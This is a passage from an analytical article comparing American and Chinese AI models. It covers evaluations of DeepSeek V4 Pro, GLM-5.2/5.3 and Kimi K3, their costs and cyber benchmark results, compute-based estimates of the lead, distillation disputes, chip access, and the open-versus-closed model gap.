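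The Decoder also objects that CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, whereas Artificial Analysis's index shows a roughly constant one. In its written findings, CAISI says only that the lag is about 8 months, not that it is growing. Artificial Analysis's index is also an imperfect check on CAISI's chart. scaling01 points out that agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the index, and that it doesn't account for how difficult each benchmark is.

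### The cost of the same work

CAISI found that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini had scored 749 to V4 Pro's 800, and the comparison counted the full cost of tasks that both models solved. In 2025, by contrast, CAISI had found that an American model did similar work for 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model.

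The list prices show why the result depends on the task.

| Price per million tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated input, from cache | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

V4 Pro costs more than twice as much for new text but only a fifth as much for text it has already processed. The lower price benefits an agent that rereads a long history at every step. The total cost also depends on how many tokens each model needs.

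CAISI's choice of GPT-5.4 mini is open to criticism, though it probably made V4 Pro look like less of a bargain than it was. CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. The price filter removed the models that V4 Pro would have undercut most easily. Michael Horowitz, another fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described V4 Pro as at least four times cheaper than its American competitors. That comparison overstates the bargain, because the leading American models were also more capable.

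DeepSeek's low list price was of limited use at first because, as McGuire noted, the company admitted it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers. Buyers with enough hardware could download the model and run it themselves, as CAISI did for its tests, but then they paid for the chips instead of paying DeepSeek's price per token.

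## Kimi K3 and after: is the American lead shrinking?

Two Chinese releases reopened the argument about the American lead within weeks of CAISI's report on V4 Pro. Zhipu, a Beijing company also known as Z.ai, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. That month a newspaper wrote that the lead had shrunk to weeks, and in late November another outlet warned of a lag of up to nine months. The two figures rest on different evidence, and the second is a forecast, so the lead probably changed by much less than the difference between them.

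### GLM-5.2: parity, four months or six

In late June David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, called GLM-5.2 "as good as the currently available models" from OpenAI and Anthropic (Geo News, *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI*, 2026). The words "currently available" excluded Claude Fable 5. On 12 June the US government had barred foreigners from using it, and Anthropic had switched it off for everyone. Sacks was also arguing against rules that would slow American companies.

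Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* put China's lag at about four months, because a Western model comparable to GLM-5.2 had come out in February. The true lag was probably longer, according to the article. Havard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment had found that earlier Chinese models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones.

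CAISI's own tests gave a figure in between. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and that its cyber skills matched those of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. CAISI had put V4 Pro eight months behind, so the lead may have shrunk by about two months in the spring. But CAISI matches each Chinese model to an American release with similar results, so its estimates move in steps.

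### Kimi K3: six weeks or five months

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agent work and none tested computer security or long documents. K3 took first place on the Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV.

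Chow (2026) wrote in the South China Morning Post article *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks". The newspaper discloses that it is owned by Alibaba, which made one of the new models he discussed. According to The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, Bloomberg Intelligence, which does research for investors, reported a record-low gap of 6%, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year.

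scaling01 converted K3's scores into months. On Artificial Analysis's index, K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind the nearest American models. On the ECI it was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind, or 6.1 months by fitted trend lines. The ECI result uses a preliminary score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated because Epoch AI had not yet published one. Its 90% interval, from 153.9 to 158.2, covers nearly four months of progress at the usual rate.

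Even so, the two indices give clearly different results, probably because Artificial Analysis heavily weights coding and agent tasks, where K3 was strong. On FrontierMath, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old. A lag of about five months would not be a record either, because Epoch AI has measured gaps as short as four months since 2023.

### Partial exploits

The British and American institutes then tested K3's cyber skills together. The table's results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), except the American ExploitBench average, which comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

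| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Exploits that let the attacker run any code | Not given | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | Not given | 1 of 10 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and gives credit for each stage. K3 earned some credit but never reached the final stage. K3 completed the network attack once, only about three months after Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

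How far K3 trails depends on which American models it is compared with. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.8 scored 5.5 points out of 16 on ExploitBench, or 34%. If the institutes scored the test as Anthropic did, K3 was roughly level with a seven-week-old American flagship and far behind only the models that were exceptional at this work.

UK AISI and CAISI call their results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting setup limited them to a few tests, and K3's overall cyber score is based only on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The evaluators also switched off the American models' safeguards, so the comparison shows more capability than an ordinary customer can get from those models. UK AISI's involvement makes the result harder to dismiss as one country judging its rival.

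### From a record low to a warning

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 in August. According to Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, it was roughly a quarter of K3's size, with about 750 billion parameters, yet beat K3 on many benchmarks and Fable 5 or Sol on some. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)* gives it 60 points on the version of the index used that month. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)* gives it 45 on the harder tests introduced in September.

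| Model | Before the September revisions | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 45 |

The change of tests alone moved GLM-5.3 from 9% to 15% behind the leader, and from one point to eight points behind Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of the new tests, GLM-5.3 scored 42% and Astra 57.7%.

In October Bloomberg Intelligence nevertheless reported that the gap had reached another record low, about 3%, after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-run China Daily, gives the figure without naming the tests behind it. It quotes Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, who put the gap at two to three months, but also Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a Chinese research academy, who saw weaknesses in harder reasoning and tool use. The 3% is hard to reconcile with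 the 15% gap on Artificial Analysis's index a few weeks earlier. Like Stanford's 2.7%, this percentage is also a poor measure of the lead in time.

By late November the headlines had reversed. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned of a lag of up to nine months, a projection based on tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Ahmed also reports the latest Artificial Analysis scores, 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a gap of 18 points. But OpenAI's Sol, released in July, had also scored 47 after the September revisions. Unless Artificial Analysis has changed its tests again, K3.1 Pro had matched a model less than five months old.

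Ahmed presents Epoch AI's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5 as a measure of the general gap, but the comparison seems to come from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which covers only computer security. On Epoch AI's cyber index, GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

The American lead may have shrunk a little, but the evidence doesn't show a steady decline. The measured lags on broad tests in this period are about four to six months, apart from K3's six weeks on Artificial Analysis's index. That is somewhat below the seven-month average since 2023, but several date from just after a Chinese release, when the lag is shortest.

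### What 16 times the compute is worth

Whether the lead lasts depends partly on how much compute each side has for its next models. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, IFP calculates that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, and IFP attributes the difference mainly to distillation.

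A rough check with round numbers gives a similar lead. Suppose that training compute grows 5-fold a year and that algorithms become 3 times as efficient, so effective compute grows 15-fold. A follower with equally good algorithms and a sixteenth of the compute then trails by

12 × ln 16 / ln 15 = 12.3 months.

Other growth rates change the answer considerably.

| Yearly growth in compute | Yearly algorithmic gain | Growth in effective compute | Lead from a 16-fold advantage |
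|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 2× | 8× | 16.0 months |
| 5× | 2× | 10× | 14.4 months |
| 5× | 3× | 15× | 12.3 months |
| 5× | 6× | 30× | 9.8 months |
| 5× | 10× | 50× | 8.5 months |
| 5× | 60× | 300× | 5.8 months |

If the algorithmic gain is 2x a year, about eight months of the expected lead are missing. At 10x, two months are missing, and at 60x, none are. IFP's conclusion therefore depends heavily on this rate, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing the assumptions behind some published rates could change them almost tenfold.

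The highest rates already include gains from distillation, so using them to forecast the lead without distillation would count that effect twice. Ho and colleagues' rate of sixfold a year excludes known distilled models. It implies a lead of nearly ten months, which leaves a little over three months to explain.

The check also assumes that both sides devote the same share of their compute to training. American companies serve many more customers, so their advantage in training compute may be smaller than their advantage in total compute. If that advantage were only 8-fold, it would be worth about nine months. But Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train and DeepSeek-V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24, a ratio of almost 16, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative.

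80,000 Hours, a careers charity that campaigns on the risks of AI, compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The comparison follows from IFP's estimate that distillation recovers half the lead. A fourfold increase in compute closes half of a 16-fold gap on a logarithmic scale, because 16 is 4 × 4. IFP calibrated its estimate on a few pieces of evidence, such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments with R1, so the estimate is much less certain than the arithmetic.

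### Distillation and the denials

Most of the direct evidence of large-scale distillation comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses and wants the government to act against them. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Alibaba accounted for 151 million of these, mostly about software engineering and long tasks.

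The method almost certainly works. After training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's most powerful model, a small DeepSeek model improved its score on a mathematics test from 14.6% to 45.8%. It is harder to show that a particular company relied on the method. The Jamestown Foundation reports that researchers led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences got Alibaba's Qwen-Max to call itself Claude and DeepSeek-V3 to name OpenAI as its creator. But the web contains a lot of text written by American models, so a developer could include such phrases in its training data unintentionally.

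The director of the White House science office accused Moonshot of distilling K3 from Fable 5 but offered the public no proof. According to the blogger ignacyr, Moonshot replied that the 37 days between the two releases were too few to train such a model. Moonshot had public access to Fable 5 for even less time, at most about 19 days, because the model was unavailable from 12 June until Washington lifted its curbs on 30 June. Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI* notes that some experts were also sceptical of the accusation. None of this rules out distillation from older Claude models.

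Interconnects also rejects distillation as the main explanation for GLM-5.3. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, seems to take distillation seriously, since he banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought distillation could keep narrowing the gap but was unlikely to let a company pull ahead. Another report said he wanted to avoid trouble with the White House.

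American companies have since made distillation harder, which offers a test of IFP's estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that distillers collect 90% to 99% less data. If distillation is worth about six months, the lag should grow noticeably over the next few Chinese releases. A small change would be ambiguous, because distillers can still see the code a model writes and the tools it uses, and resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies.

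### Methods, chips and people

Followers also learn from published work and from knowing that something is possible. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced the protein-folding system AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Chinese companies learn from one another as well. Kyle Chan notes in written testimony to a US House committee that Z.ai adopted an efficient attention method from DeepSeek.

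This channel matters, but it can't explain why the lag is shorter than the rough check predicts, because the check already treats the two sides' algorithms as equally good. If Chinese algorithms were six months behind, the expected lag would rise from about 12 months to nearly 15.

Rented chips can't explain the shortfall either, since IFP's factor of 16 includes them. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. Renting is the biggest channel, so China has a lot to lose if the United States closes it. In 2025, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Chinese companies also buy some American chips legally, including more than a million graphics cards this year, and smugglers have moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth.

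Counting only the chips each country makes, 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about 50-fold. By the rough check, that would mean a 17-month lead, so access to foreign chips may shorten China's lag by about five months. China's own chips are improving. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that Meituan, a food-delivery company, trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them. The AI Futures Project still expects Chinese chipmakers to be behind in 2027 and 2028, because they lack the most advanced manufacturing machines.

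There is less evidence for staff movement. Zilan Qian, who studies AI regulation at the research institute GovAI, cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much and have less compute for experiments. The few who return can still matter a lot. Moonshot's chief executive and Tencent's chief AI scientist both came back from the United States.

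### Open against closed

Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so writers often use the open-closed gap and the US-China gap interchangeably. The two gaps can differ, though, because some models don't fit this pattern. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is Chinese but closed, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is American but open. GLM-5.3 went from closed to open within weeks, because Z.ai offered it to subscribers before releasing the weights. If an American company published the weights of its best model, the gap between open and closed models would disappear immediately, even if Chinese models had not improved.

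Epoch AI compared open-weight and closed models up to the spring of 2026 and found that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier since January by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. These two averages don't match well, because the frontier usually takes about seven months to gain 8 points. Kimi K2.6's lag was between four and seven months. Moonshot released it in April with a score of 151.6, five months after the release of the first American model to pass that score, and it was 6 points behind the best American model at the time.

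The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that open-weight models' lag behind closed models on cyber tasks had fallen from 6–10 months to 4–7 months, NDTV reports. For misuse, this lag matters more than the gap between countries, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards.

An open model can become a serious competitor even if it stays the same number of months behind the leading models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas K3 and GLM-5.3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay Anthropic for.

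### What a change of leader would look like

K3's first place on the Arena's coding leaderboard didn't make it the most capable model. Gul suggests that no single Chinese company may ever beat the Americans at everything, and that different ones may lead in different fields, as ByteDance has arguably done in video generation. That would be a real change, but to claim general leadership, a model would have to rank first across a broad set of tests chosen in advance.

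Those tests should include held-out ones, because Chinese models have looked several months less advanced on private questions than on public ones. The tests should also stay the same throughout the comparison.

A Chinese model would then have to stay ahead for more than one release. K3 came out a week after Sol and seven weeks before Astra, so a model slightly better than K3 might have led only until September. Three successive Chinese releases that each beat the best American model at the time would be good evidence, especially if they came from more than one company.

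Unreleased models are the hardest part of the American lead to judge. Anthropic had been using an early Mythos Preview for six weeks before announcing it. ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead because American companies hold models back while Chinese companies usually release theirs quickly. If a Chinese model ranked first among public models, that could be partly because American companies were more cautious about releasing theirs. Companies could settle the question by disclosing when each model first reached its score.

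Two forecasts can be checked soon. Using trend lines, scaling01 projects that a Chinese model will reach Mythos Preview's level on the ECI around 7 March 2027, with a 90% interval from late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, says his company could match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. Even if it does so at the end of December, that will be almost seven months after Anthropic released Fable in June, which is about the average Chinese lag since 2023.
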